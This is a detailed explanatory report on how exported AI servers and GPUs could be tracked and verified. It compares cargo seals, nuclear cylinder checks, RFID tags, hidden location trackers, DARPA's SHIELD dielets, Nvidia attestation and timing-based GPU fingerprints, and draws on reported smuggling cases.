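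Devices were required to detect 95 per cent of intrusions, with a combined rate of false alarms and critical failures no higher than 0.2 per cent. The 0.2 per cent limit matters because 9.8 million containers arrived at US ports in the 2009 fiscal year. If each had carried a device, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would have meant about 20,000 unnecessary alarms. A rate of 5 per cent would have meant 490,000, more than the roughly 450,000 containers that customs scanned that year.

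The most ambitious devices were supposed to monitor all six sides of a container. L-3 Communications built a 50-pound unit with light, sound and carbon dioxide sensors. It detected 96 per cent of door openings but only 10 per cent of holes in the walls, and almost none when cargo was packed near the device. SAIC's device used radio reflections and produced so many false alarms that the testers skipped the environmental tests. The department stopped funding both.

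Devices that monitored only the doors did better. One from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) detected every door opening in valid tests, but temperature shocks, humidity and vibration caused false alarms or failures, and the testers found that it lacked built-in tamper resistance. SAIC's door device detected 98 per cent of openings in empty containers and 96 per cent in loaded ones, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on where the testers put the cargo. False alarms at the upper end of that range can make a device useless to customs officers even if it meets the detection target.

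The fourth project was a tracking tag for the outside of the container. Its manufacturer, iControl, sent 200 of these tags from Yokohama to Los Angeles in two trials, and 199 arrived. But 13 to 15 per cent suffered damage on the way, including loose connectors. If a programme had treated every damaged tag as a sign of theft, it would have had dozens of cases to investigate.

Development continued after GAO's review. GAO reported in 2012 that two of the four projects had completed operational testing at sea, which the department considered a success and used to write performance standards. By April 2013, according to GAO's follow-up, the department had also completed nearly 1,500 test runs of a related device on trucks and trains, though that number doesn't measure how well the device worked.

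False alarms would be much less of a problem for AI servers than for shipping containers, because there are far fewer servers and each is worth far more. If 3,000 servers travelled in separate crates and 5 per cent of the devices gave a false alarm, inspectors would have to open 150 crates, which is a reasonable amount of work for a consignment worth around $1.2 billion. An exporter could therefore use a more sensitive device than a busy container port could tolerate.

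GAO also warned that an intrusion detector could give a false sense of security if nobody had checked that the contents were acceptable when the container was closed. It could even lock dangerous cargo inside. US customs therefore also used radiation monitors and imaging machines, which examine the container's contents rather than its doors.

### How inspectors check a uranium cylinder

Nuclear inspectors separate these checks more carefully than customs officers do. Enrichment plants receive and ship uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts the uranium to weapons. An inspector needs a separate check to establish each of four things: which cylinder this is, whether anyone has opened it, how much material it contains and what kind of uranium that is.

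The first check is of the cylinder's metal nameplate, which international transport standards require. The nameplate gives the owner, serial number and certifications. *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026), from the industry body World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), says the industry had no standard format for the serial number and proposes a single global identifier.

A seal then provides evidence that nobody has opened the cylinder since an inspector or operator closed it. The seal keeps an earlier measurement useful but can't replace it.

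The inspector then weighs the cylinder and subtracts the tare, the weight of the empty cylinder. The tare comes from the records for that serial number, so a false identity can also produce a false quantity. Pickett and colleagues list misreported tare weights among the risks that a tracking system could reduce.

But the scale can't show how enriched the uranium is. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of uranium hexafluoride by weight, so a cylinder with a net weight of 2,000 kilograms should hold about 1,350 kilograms of uranium. In natural uranium, about 0.7 per cent of that, or roughly 10 kilograms, would be uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At 5 per cent enrichment, the cylinder would hold about 68 kilograms of uranium-235. The scale would show the same weight in both cases, to within a small fraction of a per cent.

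Inspectors therefore measure radiation as well. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy, and some of them pass through the steel, so inspectors can estimate the enrichment with a detector outside the cylinder. The method is imperfect because a handheld detector mostly detects gamma rays from the material nearest the wall, and inspectors normally measure only a sample of the cylinders. Still, it measures the uranium itself, so moving a nameplate does not affect the result.

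Researchers have tried to automate every step of the sequence. In *Integrating UF6 Cylinder RF Tracking With Continuous Load Cell Monitoring*, Oak Ridge combines radio tags with continuous weighing at mock stations where cylinders would feed uranium into a plant or receive it. The European Commission's *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* describes a system that needs no tag, because it recognises each cylinder by the microscopic pattern of its surface. This solves the problem of moved tags, but the system only identifies the cylinder, so the contents must still be checked separately.

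### The counterpart for a GPU

The comparison shows which check a tagged server would lack. The first three steps have obvious counterparts, but the fourth is harder to match.

| Question | Uranium cylinder | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is this? | Nameplate, radio tag or surface scan | Serial-number label or RFID tag |
| Has anyone opened it? | Seal | Seal on the carton or case |
| How much is inside? | Weight minus tare | Count of GPU modules |
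| Is it the controlled thing? | Gamma radiation from uranium-235 | Timed computation on each GPU |

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays constantly, and its owner cannot stop it from doing so. A GPU without power emits nothing comparable, so no detector can recognise it by its emissions through a closed carton. An X-ray image could show circuit boards and heat sinks, and would expose an empty case or one filled with bricks, but a replica built from scrapped boards could look right. Weighing the carton would be even easier to defeat, because a smuggler could add metal until the weight matched.

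The closest counterpart is to connect each GPU to power and time it on a large calculation. This test measures computing performance, which is the main basis on which the export rules control chips, just as nuclear safeguards are concerned with uranium-235. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, or roughly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. At that speed, a calculation with a billion billion operations takes a little over eight minutes. A chip at the lowest TPP threshold of 1,600 would need about 83 minutes. Real chips run below their theoretical speed, so the inspector would compare the result with that of a GPU known to be genuine.

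The inspector should choose the inputs on the spot, so that nobody can prepare answers in advance, and then check the results. The server also has to be disconnected from outside networks, or a distant GPU could run the computation. Attestation would also be useful, but it belongs in the first row of the table because it mainly identifies the chip. The US laboratory test for H200-class exports to China already covers performance.

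A large disadvantage of a timed computation is that someone has to open the carton, find a suitable power supply and run the server, whereas a radiation detector can check uranium in its sealed cylinder. Seals are therefore more valuable for GPUs in one respect, because a good measurement takes a lot of work to repeat and a seal can preserve its result for the next leg of the journey.

### What tags are good for

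Johnston and colleagues, who helped expose the weaknesses of tags, call RFID "very useful" for inventory, which means counting and locating things when nobody is trying to cheat. They object to "mission creep", when a system a company bought for stocktaking gradually becomes part of its security without anyone retesting it for that purpose.

RFID can save a company with thousands of servers a lot of time on inventory. If a worker needs one minute to find and record each printed serial number, 3,000 servers take 50 hours. An RFID reader at a loading door can record a whole pallet as it goes past. Pickett and colleagues made this argument for uranium plants, where staff typed cylinder numbers into logbooks and databases by hand and then had to track down their mistakes. They expected that spending less time on this work would give inspectors more time to notice suspicious activity.

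Reducing clerical errors also makes theft and unauthorised resale easier to detect. If clerical errors affected 2 per cent of the records for 3,000 servers, an auditor would have 60 mismatches to explain, and 10 stolen servers could easily go unnoticed among them. If tags reduced the error rate to 0.1 per cent, there would be only three clerical mismatches, and the 10 thefts would stand out. A thief could avoid detection by leaving the tags behind on dummy servers, but many thefts and unauthorised resales are less well organised than the New York scheme is alleged to have been.

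Tags can also hinder a careful smuggler, mainly by limiting the time available to move them. If fixed readers recorded every tag every few minutes, smugglers would have to move the tags without leaving a suspicious gap in the records, or control the readers as well. The software at Portsmouth could also trigger cameras when a cylinder broke a rule, such as by staying too long in one place. In a warehouse full of servers, such footage could be far more useful than the tag reading that triggered it, as the surveillance video of the dummy servers suggests.

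These benefits depend on who owns the readers. A server builder can trust its own readers at its own factory, so RFID could give it a good record of what it packed and when each carton left. Readings from a customer's warehouse are less trustworthy, because the customer may control both the tags and the readers. BIS could send an officer with a handheld reader, but that officer could just as well open a few servers and inspect the chips directly.

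No one seems to have publicly proposed using RFID tags to enforce export controls on AI accelerators, the class of chips that includes GPUs, or reported that anyone does. Manufacturers and data centres may well use the tags for ordinary stock control without attracting much attention. The proposals in Congress take a different approach, probably in part because an RFID tag needs a nearby reader. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips after their sale was already built into Nvidia's products. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, which would require "chip security mechanisms" before export and might include periodic location checks.

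## Hidden location trackers in server shipments

US authorities have reportedly hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they suspected would end up in China. Unlike an RFID tag, a tracker doesn't need a reader nearby, so it can transmit its location from a place that no inspector has visited or even knows about.

### The Reuters report

Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic told Reuters that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that were under investigation. The trackers were meant to detect diversion and help build cases against the people who profit from it. The sources said that BIS is typically involved and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Reuters published the story on 13 August 2025, and Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reproduces it.

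Five other people, all active in the AI server supply chain, said they knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in shipments from makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, and said some of the larger devices were about the size of a smartphone.

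Reuters did not name any of its seven sources, and no agency confirmed the story. Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Supermicro would not discuss its security practices. Nvidia declined to comment in one version of the story, but The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) quotes the company: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." This denial is compatible with the story, because agents could hide a device in a server carton without Nvidia's help.

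Only the two people with direct knowledge connected the trackers to the US government. The supply-chain sources did not know who had installed the devices or where on the route. Freight companies also track valuable cargo, so a large device on the outside of a box might be an ordinary commercial one. A small device hidden inside a server is harder to explain that way. The report is good evidence that some server shipments contained hidden trackers, but it does not show how many did. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities had used them in chip cases or when they had started.

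Some alleged smugglers expected to find hidden trackers. In August 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who allegedly exported AI chips illegally through their California company, ALX Solutions. Reuters quoted a message from the affidavit, in which an unnamed co-conspirator told Yang to check servers containing H200 GPUs for a tracker and added, "you must look for it carefully". The message does not show that there was a tracker. But two of Reuters' supply-chain sources, both resellers of controlled chips in China, said that they also regularly searched diverted servers. At least part of the trade therefore knew about hidden trackers before the Reuters story appeared.

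### Consent and warrants

The tactic is much older than AI chips. In 1985, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed, the US Customs Service intercepted a Hughes Aircraft shipment of export-controlled equipment at a Houston airport under a search warrant and installed a tracking device.

Agents can also work with the seller. *U.S. v. Hufford*, an appeals court decision in a drug case, describes how a man ordered two large drums of caffeine, which is used to make amphetamines, from a chemical company in Portland, Oregon, in June 1974. With the company's consent, agents took one drum to Seattle, installed a radio beeper and returned the drum to the warehouse. The beeper could lead them only to that drum, so they would have needed another way to find the second one if the buyer had sent the drums to different places. Similarly, a tracker in one carton on a pallet of servers could not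 lead agents to the other cartons if the pallet were split up.

One source told Reuters that export agents sometimes install a tracker with administrative approval and sometimes ask a judge for a warrant. A warrant makes it easier to use the data as evidence in a criminal case. A company that is not a suspect may consent to the tracker, but agents can also install one without telling the company.

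The U.S. Supreme Court has distinguished between installing a tracking device and monitoring it. In 1983, it allowed agents to follow a beeper along public roads without a warrant. In another beeper case the next year, a government lawyer argued that merely installing a "dead or silent beeper" gives the authorities no information. The Court accepted that agents could install a beeper in a container the government then owned, but ruled that they normally need a warrant to monitor it inside a private home. In 2012, it held that attaching a satellite tracker to a suspect's car and monitoring the car's movements was also a search. The simplest approach for export agents is therefore to install the tracker while a cooperative seller still owns the servers, and to get a warrant anyway if they want to use the data in court.

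### How a cargo tracker reports its position

The beepers of the 1970s sent a radio signal that agents had to follow with a receiver. A modern cargo tracker usually calculates its own position and sends it over a mobile network. Reuters did not specify which technology the hidden trackers used, but a device the size of a smartphone has plenty of room for the hardware to do both.

The tracker finds its position by receiving timed signals from satellites and calculating its distance from each one. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Under an open sky, the result is usually accurate to within several metres. A modem then sends the position and time to the investigator's computer, much as a phone sends data.

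A steel container or a warehouse roof can block the satellite signals. Some trackers then estimate their position from nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi networks. In the countryside, a position based on masts can be wrong by several kilometres, which is still accurate enough to tell Shenzhen from Kuala Lumpur but not to identify a warehouse. Without a mobile connection, the tracker may store its positions and send them later. Trackers also normally have to stop transmitting during a flight, so investigators can expect a gap of several hours between airports.

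The battery limits how often the tracker can report. A tracker with enough energy for 1,500 reports would last about ten days if it reported every ten minutes, or about a year if it reported every six hours. The longer interval is better for a shipment that may sit in a warehouse for months, but someone could empty a carton between reports. Some devices save energy by reporting often only when a motion sensor detects movement. Others have a light sensor that can detect when somebody opens the box.

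None of these sensors detects a GPU, so a tracker shows only its own location. Whether it stays with the chips depends on where someone put it. A tracker on the outside of a carton or in the foam stays with the packaging. Putting it inside a server is better, but a smuggler could still remove the GPU modules and leave the tracker behind in the case. Metal also weakens the signal, so a tracker inside the server may have the worst reception.

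### Arrival, a wrong turn and silence

Suppose an exporter sends a server to a data centre in Malaysia with a tracker hidden in the packaging. If the tracker's signal comes from the declared address, an investigator can rule out the simplest diversion, in which someone sends the whole unopened carton elsewhere. The server may still have gone elsewhere if someone repacked it and delivered the old carton, or found the tracker and put it in another box.

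In the New York case, for example, if the dummies allegedly prepared for the BIS inspection were in the real servers' original boxes, a tracker in the packaging could have reported from the declared country throughout. A tracker's arrival is therefore a reason to give the shipment lower priority, but not to record the GPUs as delivered. The server may also be moved on without its packaging in the following month, and the tracker would not show it.

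A location report from Shenzhen would be much stronger evidence, because a shipment for a Malaysian data centre has little reason to be there. The investigator should still consider innocent explanations, such as a freight company misrouting the carton or somebody reusing the packaging for other goods. The tracker's path usually helps to distinguish these from deliberate diversion. For example, a carton that spent two days at an unknown warehouse near Kuala Lumpur and then went straight to a server reseller in Shenzhen was probably not misrouted.

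Such a report would justify a full investigation and a hold on the buyer's next orders. It would not identify who had moved the carton or show that the buyer knew about the move. US agents also could not simply go to Shenzhen and open the carton. To prove a crime, they would still need messages, payment records and shipping papers connecting particular people to the diversion, and evidence that the GPUs were in the carton when it moved.

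The hardest outcome to interpret is when a tracker stops reporting. The battery may have run out, the carton may be deep inside a steel building, or the device may have no working connection in that country. A smuggler may also have wrapped it in foil or smashed it. The last known position and the way the signal disappeared can help. If the tracker had reported a falling charge for a week, a dead battery is a good innocent explanation, but three trackers that stopped within minutes of each other at the same warehouse are suspicious. If a smaller device inside the server keeps reporting, the investigator has good evidence that someone removed the others. This may be why the Dell shipment in 2024 had trackers in several places.

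How strongly a silent tracker suggests diversion also depends on how the investigator chose the shipment. In a hypothetical example, 5 per cent of trackers on honest shipments fail, and smugglers silence every tracker on the servers they divert. If an exporter tracks 1,000 ordinary shipments and smugglers divert 10 of them, about 60 trackers will go silent, only one in six of them because of diversion. If agents instead track 100 suspect shipments and smugglers divert half of them, about 52 trackers will go silent, 50 of them because of diversion. A silent tracker could therefore justify an urgent visit in the second case but only a phone call in the first.

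### Following a shipment is only part of a prosecution

The Operation Gatekeeper cases, which US authorities made public after the Reuters story, include detailed accounts of how agents found smuggled GPUs. Two BIS agents swore the statements that support the charges, Fox (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Benlin Yuan and O'Neill (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Fanyue Gong. Neither statement mentions a tracking device.

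The agents relied largely on people for information. On 10 May 2025, a representative of a logistics company told them about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers put false labels on the GPUs. A tracker in the packaging might not have survived, because the workers opened the boxes and others repacked them. O'Neill reports that agents found new tape over the anti-tampering tape.

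In the case against Yuan, a cooperating employee of his company sent agents photographs of Nvidia boxes in its Virginia office, and then a photograph of the shipping document when a carrier collected the goods on 2 June. Fox states that agents "tracked" the shipment to a warehouse in New Jersey but does not explain how. They could have used a hidden device, surveillance or the carrier's own records.

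The agents found the pallet on 3 June, labelled "Contactor controllers", in a warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports. A packing slip named a company in Germany as the recipient. By 6 June, the goods were booked on a flight two days later, with Taipei as the final destination. BIS stopped the shipment the same day, and on 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and counted 85 A100 GPUs, worth about $663,000. Following the pallet showed the agents where the goods were, but they had to open the boxes to identify the contents.

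The agents also had to decide when to stop following the pallet. If they had let it fly to Taipei, a working tracker might have revealed the real destination and perhaps the customer. But they might also have lost 85 GPUs and learned only a location. This limits how agents can use trackers, because the best evidence of diversion arrives only when the chips are out of reach. Agents can reduce the loss by letting a small shipment go to learn the route, then stopping a larger one.

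Neither complaint mentions a tracker, but this is only weak evidence that agents had none. Fox writes that his statement does not contain everything he knows, since it only has to establish probable cause. Agents also have good reason to keep a hidden device out of public papers during an investigation. If prosecutors relied on tracker data at trial, the defence could ask how agents installed the device, how accurate it was and whether anyone had moved it.

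### A few suspect shipments or all of them

Hidden trackers are useful partly because smugglers don't know which shipments contain them. Even after searching a server, a reseller can't be sure that no tracker remains. Opening and searching every server takes time and may damage it, which makes even servers without trackers more expensive to smuggle.

If every carton had the same tracker in the same place, smugglers would know what to look for and when to stop looking. Hiding trackers in a small random sample of shipments would be more promising. If 5 per cent of shipments contained one, a network that diverted 20 shipments would have a 64 per cent chance of handling at least one tracker. The results could also give a minimum estimate of how common diversion is, which agents can't get by tracking only suspicious shipments. However, most of the tracked buyers would be innocent, so warrants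 would be harder to justify, and the programme would probably depend on the sellers' consent.

Routine tracking makes more sense if it is open. An exporter could tell the buyer about the tracker and require the buyer to keep it attached until delivery, explain any long gap in its signal and then return it. At $100 per device, trackers for 3,000 servers would cost $300,000, a tiny fraction of the servers' value. Answering the false alarms would probably cost more than the devices. Openness would also matter to foreign customers, who may not want unexplained radio equipment in their data centres. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its chips, which Nvidia said did not exist.

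Open trackers work best when the person holding the cargo wants the owner to find it. One could have helped the people waiting for the relabelled GPUs in New Jersey, who apparently had no tracker of their own in a consignment worth more than $30 million. Agents had taken the goods to a government warehouse. According to O'Neill, when the goods disappeared, members of a group chat asked one of the workers for surveillance footage, the driver's details and the vehicle's licence plate.

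Even an honest buyer will eventually unpack the servers and throw away the packaging, along with any tracker in it. A device inside the case may last longer, but its battery will run out years before the GPUs stop being useful. But by then the GPUs have power, so an inspector can query the chips directly.

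## Identifiers built into the chip

Smugglers can peel off a label or throw away a tracker because both are separate from the server. An identifier inside the chip is much harder to remove. Engineers have tried to create one by embedding a tiny radio tag in the chip's package (the hard casing around the silicon), by storing a secret key in the silicon, and by measuring the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model.

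### DARPA's SHIELD programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted to stop counterfeit parts rather than smuggling. When it asked for proposals in February 2014, DARPA (2014) linked more than one million suspect electronic parts to known supply-chain compromises in the previous two years. Some counterfeits are old chips taken from scrapped equipment and sold as new. Serge Leef, who later managed the programme, said in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) that it was "really difficult" to tell recycled parts from new ones.

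Through its Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) programme, DARPA asked for a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square that a manufacturer could put inside the package of an ordinary component for less than a cent. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the dielet would combine strong encryption with sensors that detect tampering. It was also supposed to be fragile, so that a counterfeiter who tried to move it to another component would probably destroy it. DARPA's stated aim was to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable.

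To check a component, an inspector holds a small radio probe against the package. The probe powers the dielet and connects it to a verification server over the internet. The dielet must answer a cryptographic challenge, much as the better RFID tags do, and the server checks the answer.

In January 2015, DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015). Dielets are hard to handle because they are so small, so researchers made dummies to practise cutting, sorting and placing them (DARPA, 2015). The finished dielets were to have up to 100,000 transistors each.

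In *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”*, Northrop Grumman's team described its design for a dielet only 20 micrometres thick. SRI's team put two antennas on the dielet, whereas an ordinary RFID chip needs a separate, much larger antenna. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, explains that this makes the dielet easy to embed in a package. By July 2018, SRI was presenting a complete system of dielet, reader and server, according to DARPA (2018). RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* reported that Northrop Grumman's four-year project also included a reader, software, and a temperature sensor on the dielet.

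SHIELD produced working prototypes, but its ending is poorly documented. Leef told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that the programme was in its final stages and that a dielet cost less than a cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. DARPA then moved on to Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, a programme meant to build security into chips during design. DARPA doesn't seem to have published error rates for the dielet, and there is no sign that a large chip maker adopted it. Leef's figure is therefore better read as the programme manager's estimate than as a market price.

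A dielet would easily fit in a GPU's package. It covers 0.01 square millimetres, while the H100's silicon covers about 814. It would also work while the GPU was switched off, because the probe supplies the power. But the probe must almost touch the package, so an inspector would need to open the carton and the server, and perhaps remove a heat sink. A correct response would show that a genuine dielet was present, but not that the GPU around it worked.

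SHIELD also addressed counterfeiting rather than smuggling. A buyer of military parts wants to know whether they are genuine, and so is willing to hold a probe against them. A smuggled H200 is genuine and would pass the test. The dielet could help enforce export controls only if someone compared its number with an export record and knew where the probe was.

### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

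Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already contain an identifier, but it works only when the chip is on. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, which relays a December 2026 report in The Register, explains that each one receives a digital certificate during manufacture. An attestation has five steps:

1. Nvidia provisions the device key. During manufacture, the GPU receives a private key that is supposed never to leave the silicon. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature made with the private key, but not make one.
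2. Nvidia issues the certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The company uses a root key to sign certificates for lower-level keys, and one of those to sign the GPU's certificate. This is the certificate chain. Someone who trusts the root key can check every link below it.
3. The verifier, who may be an auditor or a remote service, sends the GPU a fresh random number as a challenge.
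4. The GPU puts this number in a report with measurements of its firmware (the software built into it) and its settings, and signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the certificate chain. The verifier also consults Nvidia's online service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates and whether the firmware measurements match the approved values.

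As with a cryptographic RFID tag, the fresh random number makes a recording of an old reply useless. The certificate shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU, but an export inspector needs to know whether it is one of the GPUs in a particular shipment. To make that check possible, someone has to record each GPU's identity before it leaves the factory and link it to the server's serial number and the export papers. An inspector could also use this record to discover that a label and the chip under it belong to different servers.

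The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports attestation, and developers have already demonstrated it on H100s for AI security, Transformer reports. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has more extensive attestation features, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In December 2025, Nvidia planned to release its location software for Blackwell first and was still looking for ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation. Support is least certain for Ampere chips, such as the 85 A100s that BIS agents counted in the Yuan case. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors GPUs in data centres, now uses the same built-in certificates to sign its data.

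### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a device holding a particular key answered after the verifier sent the challenge. If nobody has extracted the key, that device is the GPU in which Nvidia put it. This identifies the GPU much more reliably than a sticker does. An auditor can also count the different keys that reply, so a company can't present one GPU as two, as it could by filming the same row of servers twice.

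But a GPU has no information about its location. Its signature is the same in Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, and the reply's internet address shows only which connection carried it. This is one reason to be careful about verifying location with inventory software, which lists the GPUs in a data centre. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, assessed such tools for this purpose. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that the tools fell short on security (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026).

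A reply from one GPU proves nothing about the others in its server. If seven of eight GPUs reply, the eighth may be faulty, switched off or sold. Some missing replies are normal. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the owner of 3,000 eight-GPU servers would replace about 108 of its 24,000 GPUs each year. The auditor should ask for the faulty GPUs or for proof that the manufacturer took them back. Otherwise, someone who had sold a GPU could claim that it had broken.

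A cheap computer at the declared address could also forward the challenge to a GPU in China and return a reply with a valid signature and the right random number. The non-working dummies in the New York case could not have done this, but a replica containing a small computer and a network connection could. An inspector in the room can prevent it by disconnecting the server from outside networks and sending the challenge from a laptop that already has Nvidia's root certificate. A remote verifier can't disconnect the server, so it has to rely on the delay to detect forwarding.

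### Keys and physical access

The argument so far assumes that the key stays in the chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have weakened trust in some attestation systems. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites a 2025 Nvidia white paper to show that the company did not design its "Confidential Compute" technology, which includes attestation, to resist advanced physical attacks. Intel and AMD have likewise said that their products' protections do not cover such attacks.

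This is a reasonable position for a cloud service, where the customer rents a computer in a guarded building and mainly worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator. It is much less reassuring for export controls, because a smuggler owns the GPU and can take it to a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that such mechanisms need robust protection against physical tampering, potentially by states.

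Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler would need 24,000 keys to hide the diversion of 24,000 GPUs. A laboratory that could extract one a day would need more than 65 years to extract them all. Attestation is therefore more useful against large-scale smuggling than its weakness against a single attack might suggest. The calculation would no longer hold if somebody found a way to extract keys in minutes, or stole a key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates.

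### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU without a stored key. No two GPUs are exactly alike, even if they are the same model, and some of the differences affect the timing of their calculations. A program can measure these timing differences and use them as a fingerprint.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* relays an IEEE Spectrum article from late 2026 about location checks for AI chips and mentions an experiment that produced fingerprints for Nvidia H200s. The experiment appears to be the one Tee and Happel presented at a workshop that year.

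The program records the order in which a GPU's processing units reach a shared counter. An H200 has 132 of these units, called streaming multiprocessors, which compute in parallel. In each round, one thread (a sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor reads the counter and adds one to it, so the number a thread reads depends on its place in the order. The order varies between GPUs, so a long list of these numbers can serve as a fingerprint.

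To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel take the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, ignore the minus signs and add up the results to get a distance. For example, the distance between 4, 7, 2 and 5, 7, 1 is 1 + 0 + 1, or 2. Two fingerprints from the same GPU should be closer together than fingerprints from different GPUs.

A smuggler could record a single fingerprint and replay it, so the verifier sends a random number called a seed. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the sale, someone has to run the program on each GPU with many seeds and store the results. The verifier later picks an unused seed from this set and compares the new result with the stored one.

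Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They treated eight of each set of ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8 per cent of the checks (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 per cent), equivalent to about six mistakes in 480 checks. When they used the better match from two runs, they made no mistakes, but the confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to 1.5 per cent, or up to 360 misidentifications among 24,000 GPUs.

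The real error rate for a large fleet could be higher or lower. Finding the right GPU among 24 is easier than finding it among 24,000, because a larger group will contain more similar fingerprints. But an export inspector usually needs to compare the result only with one particular GPU's stored fingerprint. The relevant error rate is then how often a different GPU comes close enough to pass. The experiment's 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, too few to show that such false matches are extremely rare.

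The experiment also did not reproduce what happens to an exported chip. Tee and Happel say that researchers still have to establish whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, after the GPU has been switched off and on, and at different temperatures. If they change, an honest customer's GPU could fail its first check. A smuggler might also learn to simulate a GPU or run the program faster. Running it faster would undermine Tee and Happel's plan to use the response time to limit how far away the GPU could be. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, and saving 1 per cent of that would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel almost 3,000 kilometres and back, which is farther than the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen.

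Registering a GPU's fingerprints would take only about 100 minutes, assuming weekly checks for five years (260 seeds) and eight stored runs per seed. However, this would have to happen before the GPU reached a buyer who might cheat, so it would be difficult to include the GPUs that Nvidia has already sold.

Other studies support the basic idea but were even smaller or addressed a different question. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor et al., 2022) showed that a website could distinguish between identical GPUs, and presented this as a threat to privacy. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares memory delays in two L40 GPUs. The average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the multiprocessors differed by far more than the measurement noise. This is good evidence that these two GPUs could be told apart,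 but it can't provide an error rate for thousands.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy in telling two Blackwell GPUs apart, but they were different products, and the paper states that this doesn't prove the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. The method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) identifies only the model, using small differences in how GPUs round numbers. An inspector could use such a test to expose a cheaper GPU labelled as an H200, but not to identify which H200 was in the server.

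"Fingerprinting" also has an unrelated meaning in the debate about smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models...* describes how a group called UnemploymentLabs used statistical patterns in the published weights of several Chinese AI models to infer the family of chips behind them. Such patterns can suggest that a developer used Blackwell GPUs, but they cannot show which individual chips were used, where they were or whether anyone had broken export rules.

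### A GPU in a box cannot reply

Device keys and timing fingerprints both require a working, powered GPU. A GPU module also needs a server to run, and it needs adequate cooling for anything longer than a brief test, since an H100 module can draw up to 700 watts. The 300 baseboards in the Hsu case, for example, could not have responded to a challenge until somebody installed them in servers.

A remote check also requires a network connection. El Español notes that a chip that is off, in storage or offline can't report its location. Avellar and Grunewald similarly write that location checks based on attestation offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. These checks therefore miss the period when a distributor or shell company has the servers in boxes and can most easily send them elsewhere.

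A GPU may also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. A new data centre may be waiting for its electricity supply, and a bank or a defence ministry may keep its servers off the internet for security reasons. An inspector can still visit such a customer, send the challenge through a local connection and check the signature on the spot, but having to travel to the GPU removes much of the advantage over opening the server to inspect it.

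An exporter could learn more from a missing reply if it set a deadline. The sales contract might require every GPU to answer a challenge within 60 days of delivery, and the exporter could hold further orders until the buyer explained any missing replies. In the New York case, Company-1 allegedly had dummies in a warehouse in August 2025 and again in December. With such a deadline, Supermicro could have noticed that thousands of GPUs had not replied, without sending anyone to the warehouse. The group might have forwarded the challenges to the real GPUs in China, so Supermicro would also have needed to measure how long the replies took.

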